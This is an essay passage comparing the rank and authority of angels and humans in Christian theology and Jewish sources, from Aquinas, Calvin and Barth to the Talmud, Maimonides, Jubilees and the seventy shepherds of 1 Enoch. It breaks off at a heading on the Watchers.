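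The sharpest disagreement with Aquinas is over why God uses angels. Aquinas says God does so partly out of generosity towards them. Calvin denies that God uses angels in order to share his glory with them. He says God could do everything with a nod, and uses angels because people are weak and frightened. His example is the servant of the prophet Elisha, who panicked when an enemy army surrounded them. Elisha prayed, and the servant saw the mountain full of horses and chariots of fire. Calvin says people should see angels merely as hands that move to help them as God directs.

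Calvin's account explains why God would tell people about angels better than it explains why he would use them, since an angel calms no one's fears by protecting someone who never learns of it. But the account gives angels no claim to their position. It has them govern for the sake of the people they look after, who would not need them if they had nothing left to fear.

### Barth's pure witnesses

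Karl Barth (1886–1968), a Swiss Protestant theologian, discussed angels at length in volume III, part 3 of his *Church Dogmatics*. Most modern Protestants had ignored the subject. According to Osborn's *Entertaining Angels* (1994), Barth thought that earlier theologians had wrongly stressed "spirits" in the phrase "ministering spirits" (Hebrews 1:14) and looked for spirits in the philosophy of their own day. Dionysius found them in late Platonism, and Aquinas in Aristotle's immaterial minds. Barth stressed "ministering" and held that the Bible describes what angels do but gives no basis for a theory of what they are.

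Osborn illustrates the danger with a common medieval argument that there must be creatures of created spirit alone, because God is uncreated spirit, created matter exists, and humans are a mixture of created matter and created spirit. The argument works only if every possible kind of thing has to exist, a principle from Greek philosophy that Osborn does not think Christians have to accept.

In passages quoted in *Angels and Demons* (2022), a summary of this part of the *Church Dogmatics*, Barth says that angels have "no history or aims or achievements of their own". They have minds and wills only in the sense that God gives them a share in what he is doing, and an angel that tried to gain anything for itself would be a demon. The humblest creature on earth is therefore better off than the highest angel in one way, because it can belong to itself as well as to God, but the lowest angel is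 greater than the best human being because it belongs to God completely.

Barth called angels God's pure witnesses, meaning that nothing of their own gets in the way of what they point to. In the book of Judges, Manoah mistakes an angel for a human visitor and offers to cook a young goat for him. The angel refuses to eat or give its name, tells Manoah to make any burnt offering to God, and goes up in the flame of the altar. Barth also noticed that in the Gospels angels appear around Jesus' birth, resurrection and ascension but hardly at all in between. He thought that while people could see God acting directly in Jesus, the angels' light was like a candle's at noon, and that their service as witnesses will end for good when Christ returns.

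In this account, angels can safely hold great power because they have no interests that it could serve. The account created some difficulties for Barth. In *The heavenly witness to God* (2017), Mark Lindsay argues that Barth's angels end up as mediators of God's revelation, which contradicts Barth's earlier teaching on revelation and adds nothing that teaching needed. Lindsay also notes that Barth did not regard demons as bad angels. This is unsurprising, since it is hard to see how a creature with no aims of its own could rebel.

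Biblical writers also give angels something like feelings. In Luke's Gospel they rejoice when a sinner repents, and in 1 Peter they long to look into human salvation. Barth could answer that the angels' joy is a share in God's joy, but their longing to understand salvation is harder to explain this way, since God already understands it.

Osborn's broader worry is that nobody can keep outside ideas out of theology altogether, because every word theologians use already has a history. Barth's description of heaven as the mysterious side of creation does not come straight from the Bible either. This weakens Barth's objection to Aquinas, who would then only be doing openly what all theologians do.

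### Lower by nature, equal by grace

Aquinas knew all these biblical texts and did not think they contradicted him. In *Whether men are taken up into the angelic orders*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that humans can never join the angels' ranks by nature, because a human being will always be a lesser kind of thing than an angel. But in Luke's Gospel, Jesus promises that the people who rise from the dead will be equal to the angels. Aquinas concludes that grace, God's free gift, can raise a person to the same glory as any of the nine orders of angels, including the highest.

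Some theologians held that only virgins or the perfect would join the angelic orders, and that the rest of the saved would form a separate human order. Aquinas rejected this view, quoting Augustine's remark that angels and humans will form one society.

According to Aquinas, God gives angels grace in proportion to their natural gifts, so their ranking by grace follows their ranking by nature, and a lower angel never rises to a higher order. He adds in his wider discussion of the orders that natural ability only prepares angels for their rank, and that among humans it does not count at all. A person of modest intelligence could therefore equal a seraph in glory, and so rank above angels who will always have far better minds.

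Aquinas also had an answer for Hebrews 1:14. In *The Mission Of The Angels* he considers whether angels must be inferior to the people they serve, and replies that they serve God first and humans second. They serve humans because anyone who holds fast to God becomes "one spirit with God", and in that respect is above every creature, not because humans are greater than angels.

This largely reconciles the two positions. Aquinas can agree that humans are now lower than the angels and that some will eventually equal them, and he can explain why a higher being would serve a lower one. But Hebrews goes beyond equality and says that God has put all things under human feet, and Aquinas does not give the saints anything like that. He thinks grace raises them to the angels' rank, but because they still have human natures, they do not ordinarily share the angels' work of governing human affairs, even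 after death, although God sometimes lets a saint work miracles or restrain demons.

### Does government by angels end?

Aquinas thought that the angelic hierarchy will partly survive the Last Judgment. The nine orders will remain, because angels will always differ in nature and in glory. Their work of leading others to God will stop, since everyone who will reach God will have done so. He compares the angels to soldiers, whose duties in battle differ from their duties in the triumph afterwards.

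Higher angels will go on enlightening lower ones forever, even though the lower ones will learn nothing new. Aquinas compares this to knowing a conclusion through a proof. Someone who forgets one of the steps may still believe the conclusion but no longer knows it. In the same way, lower angels need the higher ones to keep the knowledge they have. Aquinas adds that angels will also go on enlightening the humans who have been saved.

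Whether this conflicts with Hebrews depends on what counts as government. A king can learn from his advisers without being subject to them, so humans could rule the world to come and still receive light from angels. But Aquinas said elsewhere that people who give advice in a sense govern those who take it. By that standard, angels would always keep some authority over humans in the world to come, even though God has not subjected that world to them. Barth avoids this problem because he thinks the angels' ministry will end. Both he and Hebrews treat angelic authority as temporary, while Aquinas thinks only some of its tasks are.

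Neither side bases humanity's future rank on human ability. Aquinas accepted that one human being already ranks above all the angels, and he quoted Ephesians to show that God has set "the Man Christ" over every principality and power. In Hebrews, Jesus leads other people to glory, and he was himself crowned for suffering death, not for being cleverer or stronger than an angel.

Popular writers sometimes make a similar claim without resting it on Christ. In *Angels and the Image of God*, Stonestreet and Padgett argue that humans have less power than angels but greater dignity, because God made humans in his image and the Bible never says the same of angels. They add that this image cannot consist in abilities, or infants and people with dementia would lack it. The point about infants is good, but the claim that only humans bear God's image relies on the Bible's silence, and Aquinas thought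 that angels bear it too. Dignity also doesn't give anyone a right to rule, since infants have dignity but no such right.

The argument in Hebrews therefore gives little comfort to someone who does not share the writer's belief about Jesus. Without that belief, the argument rests on Psalm 8 alone, which names only animals among the things humans rule.

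## The Jewish debate over whether humans or angels rank higher

Like Hebrews, the rabbis of late antiquity used Psalm 8 to compare humans with angels. The psalmist asks "what is man" in wonder that God cares for something so small, but in several rabbinic stories angels ask God the same question as a complaint, because they think he shouldn't care for humans.

Most of these stories come from the Babylonian Talmud, the Jerusalem Talmud, and midrash, the rabbis' collected interpretations of scripture. Rabbinic stories and sermons are much less binding than rabbinic law, so later Jewish thinkers could disagree about angels without rejecting the Talmud.

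### The angels object to Adam

In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 38b), Rav Yehuda reports in the name of his teacher Rav that God created a group of angels before he made the first human. God asked whether they agreed to "fashion a person in our image" (Sefaria's translation). They asked what this creature would do, and when God told them, they answered by quoting Psalm 8. God stretched out his little finger and burned them. A second group gave the same answer, and God burned them too. The third group said that the earlier angels had gained nothing by speaking up, and that the whole world was God's to do with as he wished.

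Sefaria's *Angels and Humans* continues the story to the Flood and the tower of Babel, when people behaved as badly as the first angels had feared. The surviving angels said that the first angels had been right. God replied with a verse from Isaiah promising to carry his people until they are old and grey.

God never disputes the angels' forecast. In this story, angels can be right about how humans will behave and still have no veto over whether humans should exist. Their consent also means little, because the only angels who agree have just seen what happened to those who refused. Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, uses the story in *Why Were We Created* to ask why God risked making a creature that could destroy the order he had made.

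In Genesis Rabbah, a midrash on Genesis, the angels disagree over whether God should create humans. As translated in Reconstructing Judaism's *Midrash Creation of Humanity* (2022), Lovingkindness is in favour because humans will do loving acts, and Truth is opposed because they are "all lies". Justice is also in favour, while Peace expects nothing but strife. God throws Truth to the ground, and the angels protest. According to Rabbi Huna of Sepphoris, God makes Adam while the angels are still arguing.

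Both stories explain why God says "let us make man" in Genesis, a plural that some readers took as evidence of more than one creator. Elsewhere in Genesis Rabbah, Moses complains to God that the wording will encourage heretics. God tells him to write it anyway, so that important people will learn to consult those below them. On this account, God consults the angels out of courtesy and can ignore their answer.

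In one midrash, God asks the angels to name the animals and they cannot, but Adam can. Commentary's *Cedars of Lebanon Not on the Side of the Angels* prints a text in which Adam then names himself, after the earth he came from, and then God. "Behold his wisdom," God tells the angels. Aquinas thought that angels know the nature of every earthly thing, so he could not have accepted this story as literal history. The storyteller may mean only that a creature made from earth is more familiar with earthly things.

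### Moses answers the angels

In Sefaria's *Shabbat 88b-89a*, Rabbi Joshua ben Levi tells of a later quarrel. When Moses goes up to heaven to receive the Torah, God's teaching and law for Israel, the angels ask what "one born of a woman" is doing among them. They call the Torah a treasure that God had hidden for 974 generations before he created the world. (The figure is a thousand minus twenty-six, because one psalm mentions a word for a thousand generations and Moses belonged to the twenty-sixth.) They quote "what is man" again, and add the line near the start of Psalm 8 that places God's majesty above the heavens, where they think the Torah should stay.

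God tells Moses to answer them. Moses is afraid that they will burn him with their breath, so God tells him to hold on to the throne. He then goes through the Ten Commandments:

| Commandment | What Moses asks the angels |
|---|---|
| I am the Lord, who brought you out of Egypt | Did you go down to Egypt? Were you Pharaoh's slaves? |
| Have no other gods | Do you live among idol-worshippers? |
| Keep the Sabbath | Do you work, so that you need rest? |
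| Do not misuse God's name | Do you do business that might lead you to swear falsely? |
| Honour your father and mother | Do you have parents? |
| Do not murder, commit adultery or steal | Is there jealousy among you? Do you have an evil inclination? |

The angels give in at once. They repeat the psalm's praise of God's name "in all the earth" but, like its last verse, leave out the words about the heavens. Each then gives Moses a gift. The Angel of Death tells him how to stop a plague with incense.

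Moses argues that the law would be wasted on angels, because someone who never wants another person's property has no use for a rule against theft. Humans have what the rabbis called the evil inclination, a pull towards wrongdoing that they must resist. Moses does not say that humans are better than angels, and taken alone, his argument proves only that humans need the Torah more, just as sick people need medicine more than healthy people do without ranking above them.

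The argument ranks humans higher only if obedience is worth more from a creature that could have disobeyed, since humans can then offer God something that angels cannot. The storyteller seems to assume this, because his angels want the Torah as an honour, and Moses wins it from them by pointing to human weakness. But Moses's last question, about jealousy, is awkward because the angels seem rather jealous when they resent a newcomer and want to keep a treasure for themselves.

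Rabbi Akiva also thought that choice separates humans from angels. In Genesis, God says that Adam "has become like one of us" after he eats the forbidden fruit. Akiva's colleague Pappias took this to mean that Adam had become like an angel. Hadran's *Righteous Human Beings are Better than Angels* (2025), a set of sources from a group that promotes Talmud study by women, includes Akiva's reply that God had set before Adam a way of life and a way of death, and that Adam chose death. The ability to choose therefore gives humans only a chance to rank above angels.

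In Sanhedrin 93a, Rabbi Yohanan ranks only some people above angels, saying that "the righteous are greater than the ministering angels". His proof comes from the book of Daniel, where King Nebuchadnezzar throws three Jews into a furnace because they will not worship a statue. The king then sees four figures walking about unhurt, one of them like "a son of the gods". According to Sefaria, the three men rank higher because the king mentions them before the fourth figure, the angel.

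The order in which a pagan king counted the figures in the fire is weak evidence about the ranks of heaven. The episode itself is better evidence, because the men had risked their lives and the angel beside them had nothing to fear from the fire. Later on the same page, Nebuchadnezzar puts two false prophets through the same test and they burn, so the rabbis clearly didn't think that being human was enough to outrank an angel.

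Elsewhere the rabbis compare angels with Israel as a whole. In Hullin 91b, one of the passages behind Hadran's *Humans and Angels* (2026), they teach that Israel is dearer to God than the angels are. Israel may sing to God at any hour, but the angels sing only once a day, or less often by other accounts, and must wait until Israel has sung. This is a claim about God's affection, which need not match ability. The rabbis still used angels as models for worship, telling people to pray with their feet together because the angels in Ezekiel's vision had a single straight foot.

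### Why people should not pray to Michael or Gabriel

Even if the righteous rank higher, angels are far more powerful than people, but in the Jerusalem Talmud Rabbi Judan tells people in trouble not to ask angels for help. He contrasts God with a Roman patron, a powerful man who protected people of lower status in return for their loyalty. A client in trouble has to stand at the patron's gate while a slave announces him, and the patron may not let him in. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Berakhot 9*, God wants people in trouble to "cry neither to Michael nor to Gabriel" but to him, and he will answer at once.

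Other rabbis in the same passage list more of the patron's failings. He promises to stand by his client through the arrest and the trial but is absent at the hanging. He complains when a client bothers him too often, and his power stops at the border of his province. God, by contrast, hears a whisper from behind a pillar in a synagogue, although even the lowest heaven is five hundred years' walk from the earth.

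The rabbis still believed that angels help people. In the same passage, God sends an angel to shut the lions' mouths for Daniel, and Bar Qappara says that an angel took the shape of Moses so that Moses could escape from Pharaoh. Judan objects to treating such a helper as a power that can grant favours itself. Jewish practice has not always followed him. The ninth-century prayer book of Amram Gaon includes an appeal to heavenly intermediaries to bring Israel's prayers before God, and rabbis have long argued over such appeals.

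The hardest biblical passage for Judan is in Exodus 23, where God promises to send an angel ahead of Israel in the desert and warns the people to obey him, because he will not pardon their offences and "my name is in him". In another story in Sanhedrin 38b, Rav Idit tells a heretic that this angel is Metatron, whom the Bible never names but some later Jewish writers ranked as the highest angel. The heretic asks why Jews do not worship Metatron. Rav Idit answers by reading the Hebrew words for "do not rebel against him" as "do not exchange me for him". He adds that Israel would not accept Metatron even as a courier, because Moses asked God not to move the people on unless God himself came with them.

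Bahya ben Asher, who wrote in Spain around 1300, followed an older midrash in reading the line about pardon as a limit on the angel's power. He wrote that the angel "has no authority to forgive any sin" (as translated in Sefaria's *Torah Study*, 2025), because God keeps that authority for himself. Maimonides pointed out that angels do not appear to whole nations. He says in the *Guide* that the angel speaks to a prophet, who passes on the instructions that the people must obey. A synagogue's source sheet, *Mishpatim 5786* (2026), reproduces the passage.

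In Genesis, the angels at Sodom tell Lot that they are going to destroy the city, but one of them later admits that he "cannot do anything" until Lot is safe. The eleventh-century French commentator Rashi says that this admission was their punishment. They had spoken as if the destruction were their own doing, so they had to stay until they said that it was not in their power.

### Metatron and the second power

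In Hagigah 15a, the second-century scholar Elisha ben Avuya sees Metatron in heaven, where Metatron has permission to sit while he writes down the merits of Israel. Elisha has learned that nobody in heaven sits. Sefaria's *The "other" rabbi* describes him wondering whether "there are two authorities". The thought leads him into heresy, and the rabbis call him Aher, "Other". Heavenly officials then take Metatron from his place, strike him with sixty rods of fire and ask why he did not stand up when he saw Elisha. Afterwards they let him erase Elisha's merits.

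The angel Metatron had permission to sit, so his only fault was a small one, letting Elisha go on thinking that Metatron might rule beside God. His punishment of sixty strokes corrects the mistake, because nobody would take a beaten official for a second God. The story is hard on Elisha, who drew a fairly reasonable conclusion from a rule he had learned. But *Structure and Ideology in the Aher Narrative* (Rovner, 2012) describes the wider story as one of apostasy and rehabilitation. By the end, two later rabbis have won Elisha a place in the world to come, so an angel's judgment on a man was evidently not final.

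Metatron is much grander in 3 Enoch, a Jewish mystical work of uncertain date. In Odeberg's translation, *Enoch 3*, he tells Rabbi Ishmael that he used to be Enoch, the man in Genesis who walked with God until God took him. Some angels object to his arrival and remind God that the first angels advised against creating humans, but God sets him over them anyway. Yishai Kiel's *Enoch's Walk with God Ends Badly in Babylonia* quotes a passage in which God gives him a robe and a crown of forty-nine stones. God also calls him "the Lesser YHWH", using God's own name, and cites the line from Exodus about God's name being in an angel.

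As in Hebrews, a human being now holds the highest office in heaven. But in Hebrews, sitting at God's right hand is proof that Jesus ranks above every angel, whereas in 3 Enoch, Metatron's throne causes Elisha's mistake, and another angel beats Metatron and makes him stand. Although God has raised Metatron above the angels, he holds his position only as God's servant.

### Saadia, Ibn Ezra and Maimonides

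Medieval Jewish philosophers argued about rank more systematically than the rabbis had. Saadia Gaon (882–942), who headed the rabbinic academy of Sura in Babylonia, held that humans are the purpose of creation. He begins the fourth part of his *Book of Beliefs and Opinions* by arguing that in nature the most valuable thing is in the middle, like the kernel in its husk, the yolk in the egg and the heart in the chest. He adds that the earth is in the middle of the heavens and that humans are the best of the things on it.

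Saadia then lists what humans can do, such as remembering the past, planning ahead, taming animals and working out the motions of the stars. He challenges anyone to find another creature with the same advantages. He concludes that God is right to give humans commandments and to reward and punish them. He also answers the objection that humans are small, sickly and short-lived, arguing that their minds reach beyond the heavens, that illness teaches them humility and that their lives continue in the world to come.

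Saadia's argument from position fails because the earth is not in the middle of the universe. Even when people thought it was, many philosophers regarded the centre as the lowest place and the outermost heavens as the noblest. His argument from responsibility does not depend on astronomy. It is close to Moses' answer to the angels, but Saadia draws a larger conclusion from it, that the world was made for humans.

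Abraham Ibn Ezra (about 1089–1164), a Spanish poet, astronomer and biblical commentator, thought that Saadia had ranked humans too high. According to *Abraham Ibn Ezra's "Secrets" in the Early and Later Torah Commentaries* (Kreisel, 2020), he attacked Saadia's view in the commentaries on Genesis and Exodus that he wrote in Italy in the 1140s, and again at greater length in France in the 1150s. In the earlier commentary on Exodus 23:20, Ibn Ezra argues that humans resemble angels only in having a rational soul, and that even the heavens, which rank below the angels, are superior to humans. He cites Psalm 8, which describes the heavens as the work of God's fingers and which the angels in the Talmud also use to argue that humans are lowly.

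In his comment on Genesis 1:1, he also points out that the prophets are the noblest human beings and that they bowed to angels. Joshua fell on his face before the commander of God's army, called him "my lord" and called himself his servant. This argument is better than the one from the heavens but not conclusive, since people may bow to an ambassador out of respect for the king who sent him.

These arguments rest on a picture of the universe as three worlds. In *Commentary*'s translation of Ibn Ezra, the lowest world contains metals, plants and animals, with man alone at the top. The planets and stars make up the middle world, and angels without bodies make up the highest. In his later commentaries, Ibn Ezra identifies the angels with the movers of the heavenly spheres, which in Aristotelian astronomy were minds that kept the heavens turning. He says they never change or perish and "lack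 nothing". He also thought that "the image of God" in Genesis refers to an angel, which would make even humans' special dignity depend on their resemblance to a higher being.

Ibn Ezra did not conclude that angels rule in their own right. He rejected the claim that God appointed one angel to rule the world, and Kreisel thinks he agreed with Saadia on this point. He accepted that there are angels of the nations, with Michael as Israel's. But he also thought that a person who holds fast to God can receive good things that the order of the heavens had not allotted, so humans could bypass the higher powers by appealing to God.

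Maimonides (1138–1204) went further than Ibn Ezra in making angels part of philosophy. In *Guide* II:6, he says that the angels of scripture are what Aristotle called separate intellects, the bodiless minds that move the spheres and through which God governs the world. He also uses "angel" for anything that carries out God's orders, including natural forces. He complains that a man who passes for one of the sages of Israel will happily believe that an angel made of fire enters the womb and shapes the child, but will reject the idea that God gave the seed a power to form the child and that this power is the angel.

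In the third part of the *Guide*, Maimonides mocks people who think that everything exists for their sake and who call the whole world evil when something goes wrong for them. He holds that humans are the best of the things that come into being and perish on earth, but very low compared with the spheres and the intellects. He says that a person who walked every day would need about 8,700 years to get from the centre of the earth to the top of Saturn's sphere, and that the earth is only a point compared with the sphere of the stars.

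Maimonides's main argument concerns purpose and does not depend on the size of the universe. If everything exists for the sake of humans, but God could have made humans without the heavens, then the heavens serve no purpose. Those who think everything exists for humans must also say what humans are for. They may say that humans exist to worship God, but God gains nothing from worship. If they say that worship makes humans better, they must explain why God wanted better humans. The only answer left is that God willed it, and that answer applies equally to the angels and the stars. He concludes that God intended every creature for its own sake.

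Angels may still look after people, but Maimonides does not think this makes humans the purpose of the universe. He compares someone who draws that conclusion to a townsman who thinks the king exists to keep burglars out of his house. The king does make the townsman safer, but protecting one house is not the king's purpose.

The three thinkers disagree partly because they compare humans with different things. Saadia praises human intellect by listing abilities that other creatures on earth lack. Ibn Ezra and Maimonides compare it with the minds that move the heavens and find it inferior. All three believe that humans choose freely. In his code of Jewish law, Maimonides sides with Akiva on Adam becoming "like one of us" and says that humans are the only species that can know good and evil and do whatever it wants, but he does not think that this raises humans above the angels.

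Their deepest disagreement is therefore over purpose. Saadia thinks God must have made the rest of creation for the creature he commands, rewards and punishes. Maimonides sees no reason to think God made it for any one creature, and he has the better argument, because a creature can be uniquely responsible without being the reason other things exist.

### Can angels without an evil inclination rule or rebel?

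If angels have no evil inclination, as Moses argued, they may only carry out instructions. Maimonides comes close to this view in his commentary on the Mishnah, the code of law on which the Talmud is based. He writes that people must not worship angels or use them as intermediaries, because angels have no judgment or choice in what they do. In the *Guide*, however, he says that the intellects know what they are doing and choose it, within the task God has given them. His evidence includes the angel who told Lot that he could do nothing until Lot was safe. Unlike humans, the intellects always choose what is good.

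Such angels can use discretion in governing, as an honest official does within the limits of the job, but they cannot rebel because they never want anything that would give them a reason to. Since they have no temptation to resist, their reliability is not an achievement, and people who think merit comes from resisting temptation can rank a good human above them.

The angels in the rabbis' stories are less reliable. They argue with God, resent Moses and take credit for destroying Sodom. But they give way when God or Moses answers them, and God destroys the two groups that object to Adam's creation before they can do anything worse. None of these angels tries to overthrow God or to rule humans against his will.

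Other Jewish sources do say that angels fell. In Genesis 6 the "sons of God" take human wives, and 1 Enoch and Jubilees, Jewish works from before the time of Jesus, identify them as angels who had abandoned their place. Some rabbis rejected this reading. In Genesis Rabbah, Rabbi Simeon ben Yohai calls them the sons of judges and curses anyone who says otherwise. Yet in Yoma 67b the school of Rabbi Ishmael connects the scapegoat of the Day of Atonement with the sin of Uzza and Azael, whom Rashi identifies as angels who came down to earth.

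A midrash preserved in the medieval collection *Yalkut Shimoni* reconciles this story with Moses' claim. When the generation before the Flood turns to idols, the angels Shemhazai and Azael remind God that they had warned him, and again quote "what is man". God replies that if they lived on earth, the evil inclination would rule them too, and they would be worse than humans. They ask him to let them try. Soon after they arrive, Shemhazai desires a beautiful woman, and both angels go on to take human wives. Shemhazai eventually repents and hangs himself upside down between heaven and earth, but Azael never repents. On this account, angels are good in heaven because nothing there tempts them.

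## Ancient accounts of angels who misused power or refused their place

Several works older than the midrash about Shemhazai and Azael describe angels who abused their power over humans or refused to keep the place God had given them. Some are scripture for Jews and Christians, and others mainly for Ethiopian Christians. One, the *Life of Adam and Eve*, is not in any Bible, but medieval Christians read it widely.

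### Angels of the nations

In Deuteronomy 32, Moses recites a long poem shortly before his death. Verses 8 and 9 describe how God divided humanity into peoples, fixed their borders and took Israel as his own share. He set the borders "according to the number of" some group, but the manuscripts differ on which. The standard Hebrew text, the Masoretic, has "the sons of Israel". Most manuscripts of the Septuagint have "the angels of God", while a few have "sons of God", as does a Hebrew fragment among the Dead Sea Scrolls from Qumran.

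The reading "sons of Israel" has some logic, since Genesis 10 lists seventy nations and, by the Hebrew count, seventy members of Jacob's family later went down to Egypt. Heiser (2001), in *Deuteronomy 32:8 and the Sons of God*, objects that there would be little point in matching pagan nations to a family that did not yet exist, whereas heavenly beings already did. He also points to Ugarit, an ancient city on the Syrian coast, whose myths gave the chief god El seventy sons.

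A copyist might have accidentally changed "sons of Israel" to "sons of God" by skipping the first letters of "Israel", which ends in *el*, a Hebrew word for God. Heiser answers that this slip would leave only *el*, whereas one Qumran fragment clearly has the longer *elohim* and another has room for extra letters. The versions also differ at verse 43, where the Qumran text and the Septuagint include a call for heavenly beings to bow to God that the Masoretic text lacks. Two such differences in one poem look more like the result of editing than of accident.

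*The Sons of Israel or God?* (2023), an article on TheTorah.com, suggests that the oldest text may have had *el*, which a scribe could have turned into "Israel" by adding only three letters. According to the Biblical Archaeology Society, the biblical scholar Ronald Hendel thinks scribes changed the verse because "sons of God" sounded polytheistic. Angels still appeared in later Jewish interpretation. Targum Pseudo-Jonathan, an Aramaic version, explains the number by both the angels and the Israelites who went to Egypt.

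Even with the reading "sons of God," Deuteronomy 32:8 says only that there were as many nations as heavenly beings. A translators' note in *The Dead Sea Scrolls And Septuagint Solve A Mystery* takes the verse to mean that God gave angels jurisdiction over the nations and kept Israel for himself. Other passages support this interpretation. In Deuteronomy 4:19, God allots the sun, moon and stars to the other peoples, and in Sirach, a Jewish book in Catholic and Orthodox Bibles, he appoints a ruler for every nation except Israel. Bonino thinks that many of the Bible's angels are former pagan gods whom Israel demoted to servants, with tasks such as watching over particular nations. The writer of Hebrews used the Septuagint and may have had Deuteronomy 32:8 in mind when denying that God has put angels in charge of the world to come.

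The book of Daniel, which is in both the Jewish and Christian Bibles, describes angels in conflict. Most scholars date it to about 165 BCE, although its stories are set under Babylonian and Persian rule. In chapter 10, a heavenly visitor tells Daniel that the prince of Persia blocked his way until Michael, "one of the chief princes", came to help. The visitor must go back to fight the prince of Persia, and after that the prince of Greece will come. This sequence follows earthly history, since Alexander the Great conquered the Persian empire.

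Daniel does not mention who appointed these princes or what they wanted, so Gregory the Great could interpret Persia's prince as a good angel. A simpler reading is that a prince who obstructs God's messenger has put his own nation first.

Jubilees, in which an angel retells Genesis and part of Exodus to Moses, gives a much harsher explanation. In the translation that St. Mary's University hosts, the angel says that all peoples belong to God, but that God "made spirits rule over all in order to lead them astray" (15:31). The angel adds that God set no angel or spirit over Israel, because he alone rules it. According to COJS's *Book of Jubilees*, the book was written in Hebrew in Palestine before 150 BCE. According to translation.bible's *The Book of Jubilees*, complete copies survive only in Ge'ez, the classical language of Ethiopia, where the Orthodox Tewahedo church includes the book in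 its Bible.

Taken literally, this means that the spirits do not abuse their office by misleading the nations, since that is its purpose. An earlier episode makes the idea a little less strange. Posen Library's *Noah’s Prayer for His Sons* describes how demons begin to corrupt Noah's family after the Flood. Noah asks God not to let them rule the living, since "Thou alone canst exercise dominion over them" (*Jubilees 10:6*). God orders his angels to bind all the demons, but their chief, Mastema, asks to keep some because humans are so wicked, and God leaves him a tenth. In Jubilees, then, God permits harmful spiritual rulers partly as a response to human evil. This explains why nations might suffer under such rulers, but not why they should be answerable for being misled.

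### The judges of Psalm 82

In Psalm 82, God takes his place in a heavenly council and accuses the *elohim* there of judging unjustly and favouring the wicked. He tells them to give justice to the weak, the orphan and the poor. The *elohim* understand nothing, and the foundations of the earth shake. God tells them that although they are gods and sons of the Most High, they will "die like mortals". The psalmist then asks God to judge the earth himself, because all the nations belong to him.

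Jewish and Christian readers have often avoided interpreting the psalm as God speaking to other gods. Some commentators took the *elohim* to be human judges. Some rabbis applied the words to Israel, which they said became like the angels when it accepted the Torah at Sinai and became mortal again when it worshipped the golden calf. In John's Gospel, Jesus says the psalm gives the name "gods" to those who received God's word.

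The death sentence makes poor sense if the judges are human, because they would die anyway. The closing line about the nations also fits heavenly rulers better than local magistrates. At least some ancient Jews read the passage that way, since one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, about the biblical priest Melchizedek, applies the accusation to an evil angel called Belial and his spirits.

These judges hold a real office and have failed the people it was meant to protect. God does not accuse them of seizing the office or exceeding their powers. He punishes them by taking away the immortality that set them above humans, so in this psalm a superior nature can be lost along with the office.

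### The seventy shepherds

The fullest ancient account of angels who exceed their authority is in 1 Enoch, a collection of originally separate Jewish works. Fragments of four of its five parts were found among the Dead Sea Scrolls in the original Aramaic (Schiffman 1998, *1 Enoch, Book of Watchers*). The New Testament letter of Jude and several early Christian writers quote 1 Enoch. Rabbis set it aside from about the second century and most churches from about the fourth, but Ethiopian Christians kept it in their Bible.

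In chapters 85 to 90 of *1 Enoch*, Enoch dreams the history of the world. The introduction to Fortress Press's scholarly translation dates the vision in its present form to between 164 and 160 BCE, when Judas Maccabeus was leading a Jewish revolt against Greek rule. Humans appear as animals, the archangels as men and the fallen angels as stars. Israel is a flock of sheep, foreign nations are wild beasts and birds of prey, and the Temple is a high tower. The flock's shepherds have human form, like the archangels, which is good evidence that they are angels too.

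In the translation reproduced in St. Mary's University's *Selections from 1 Enoch*, the sheep have left their Lord's house and killed most of the messengers he sent, and he leaves them to the beasts. He then summons seventy shepherds to pasture the flock, each in his own time. The sheep are "duly numbered", and the shepherds may kill only those the Lord tells them to destroy.

Before the shepherds act, the Lord tells a scribe that they will destroy more sheep than he has commanded. The scribe must record every killing under the name of the shepherd responsible and note whether the Lord ordered it or the shepherd chose it. He must also count the sheep that shepherds hand over to others for destruction. He may not rebuke the shepherds or let them know what he is doing.

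The shepherds serve in four groups, and the vision divides Israel's history among them:

| Period | Shepherds | What happens to the flock |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the exile in Babylon | 12 | Lions and leopards devour most of the sheep, and the beasts burn the tower |
| From the return to Alexander | 23 | Three sheep come back and help rebuild the tower, but the bread on its table is impure |
| From Alexander into the second century BCE | 23 | Eagles, kites and dogs eat the sheep down to the bone |
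| Up to the end | 12 | Some lambs begin to see, and a great-horned ram fights the birds |

The shepherds do much of their damage by abandoning the sheep to the lions. Each shepherd hands the remaining sheep, by number, to the next. The scribe brings his book to the Lord, who reads it and puts it down. Later the scribe reads it to him again and pleads for the sheep, but the Lord puts the book beside him and leaves. In the last period the shepherds urge the ravens to smash the ram's horn, and the scribe helps the ram. The scribe reports that the last twelve shepherds killed more sheep than those before them.

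At the judgment, the Lord sits on a throne in Israel's land, and the books are open before him. He tries the fallen stars first. Then he calls for the shepherds who "took and killed more than I commanded them", and they stand before him in bonds. Finally he tries the sheep who stayed blind. All three groups are thrown into abysses of fire.

The shepherds are guilty of killing more sheep than they were allowed. Because they had permission to kill some, only the numerical limit clearly separates obedience from cruelty. The scribe's record makes it possible to convict each shepherd of particular deaths, including those of sheep he left to the lions. None of the shepherds offers a defence, and their higher rank does not protect them from the same punishment as the blind sheep.

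The arrangement protects the flock poorly. The scribe can only watch, and his record cannot deter the shepherds because they do not know about it. If they had known, some might have stopped. The author does not explain the secrecy, although one possible reason is that angels who knew they were being observed would act cautiously and hide how they would otherwise behave. The sheep suffer under this arrangement for several centuries. The master knows that his shepherds will kill too many, forbids anyone to warn them and could stop them at any time, so he seems partly responsible for what they do.

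The author was probably trying to answer a different problem. The prophets had taught that foreign conquest was a punishment for Israel's sins, but the suffering seemed greater than the sins deserved. Zechariah had already said that when God was only a little angry, the nations made the disaster worse. In 1 Enoch, the angels are responsible for the excess. The punishment God ordered is just, and he will punish the angels for going beyond it. This assures readers that God has noticed the wrong, but it doesn't explain why he waits to punish it.

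The author mentions no new shepherds after the judgment. The surviving sheep live in a new house, and the other animals bow to and obey them. A white bull is born, and all the animals become white cattle like it. Fortress Press takes this to mean that the difference between Jews and other nations disappears.

Jewish writers of the second century BCE disagreed about the relationship between angels and Israel. In Daniel, the angel Michael protects Israel. A dream in 1 Enoch puts seventy angels over Israel as a punishment, and Jubilees denies that any angel rules it.

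### The Watchers

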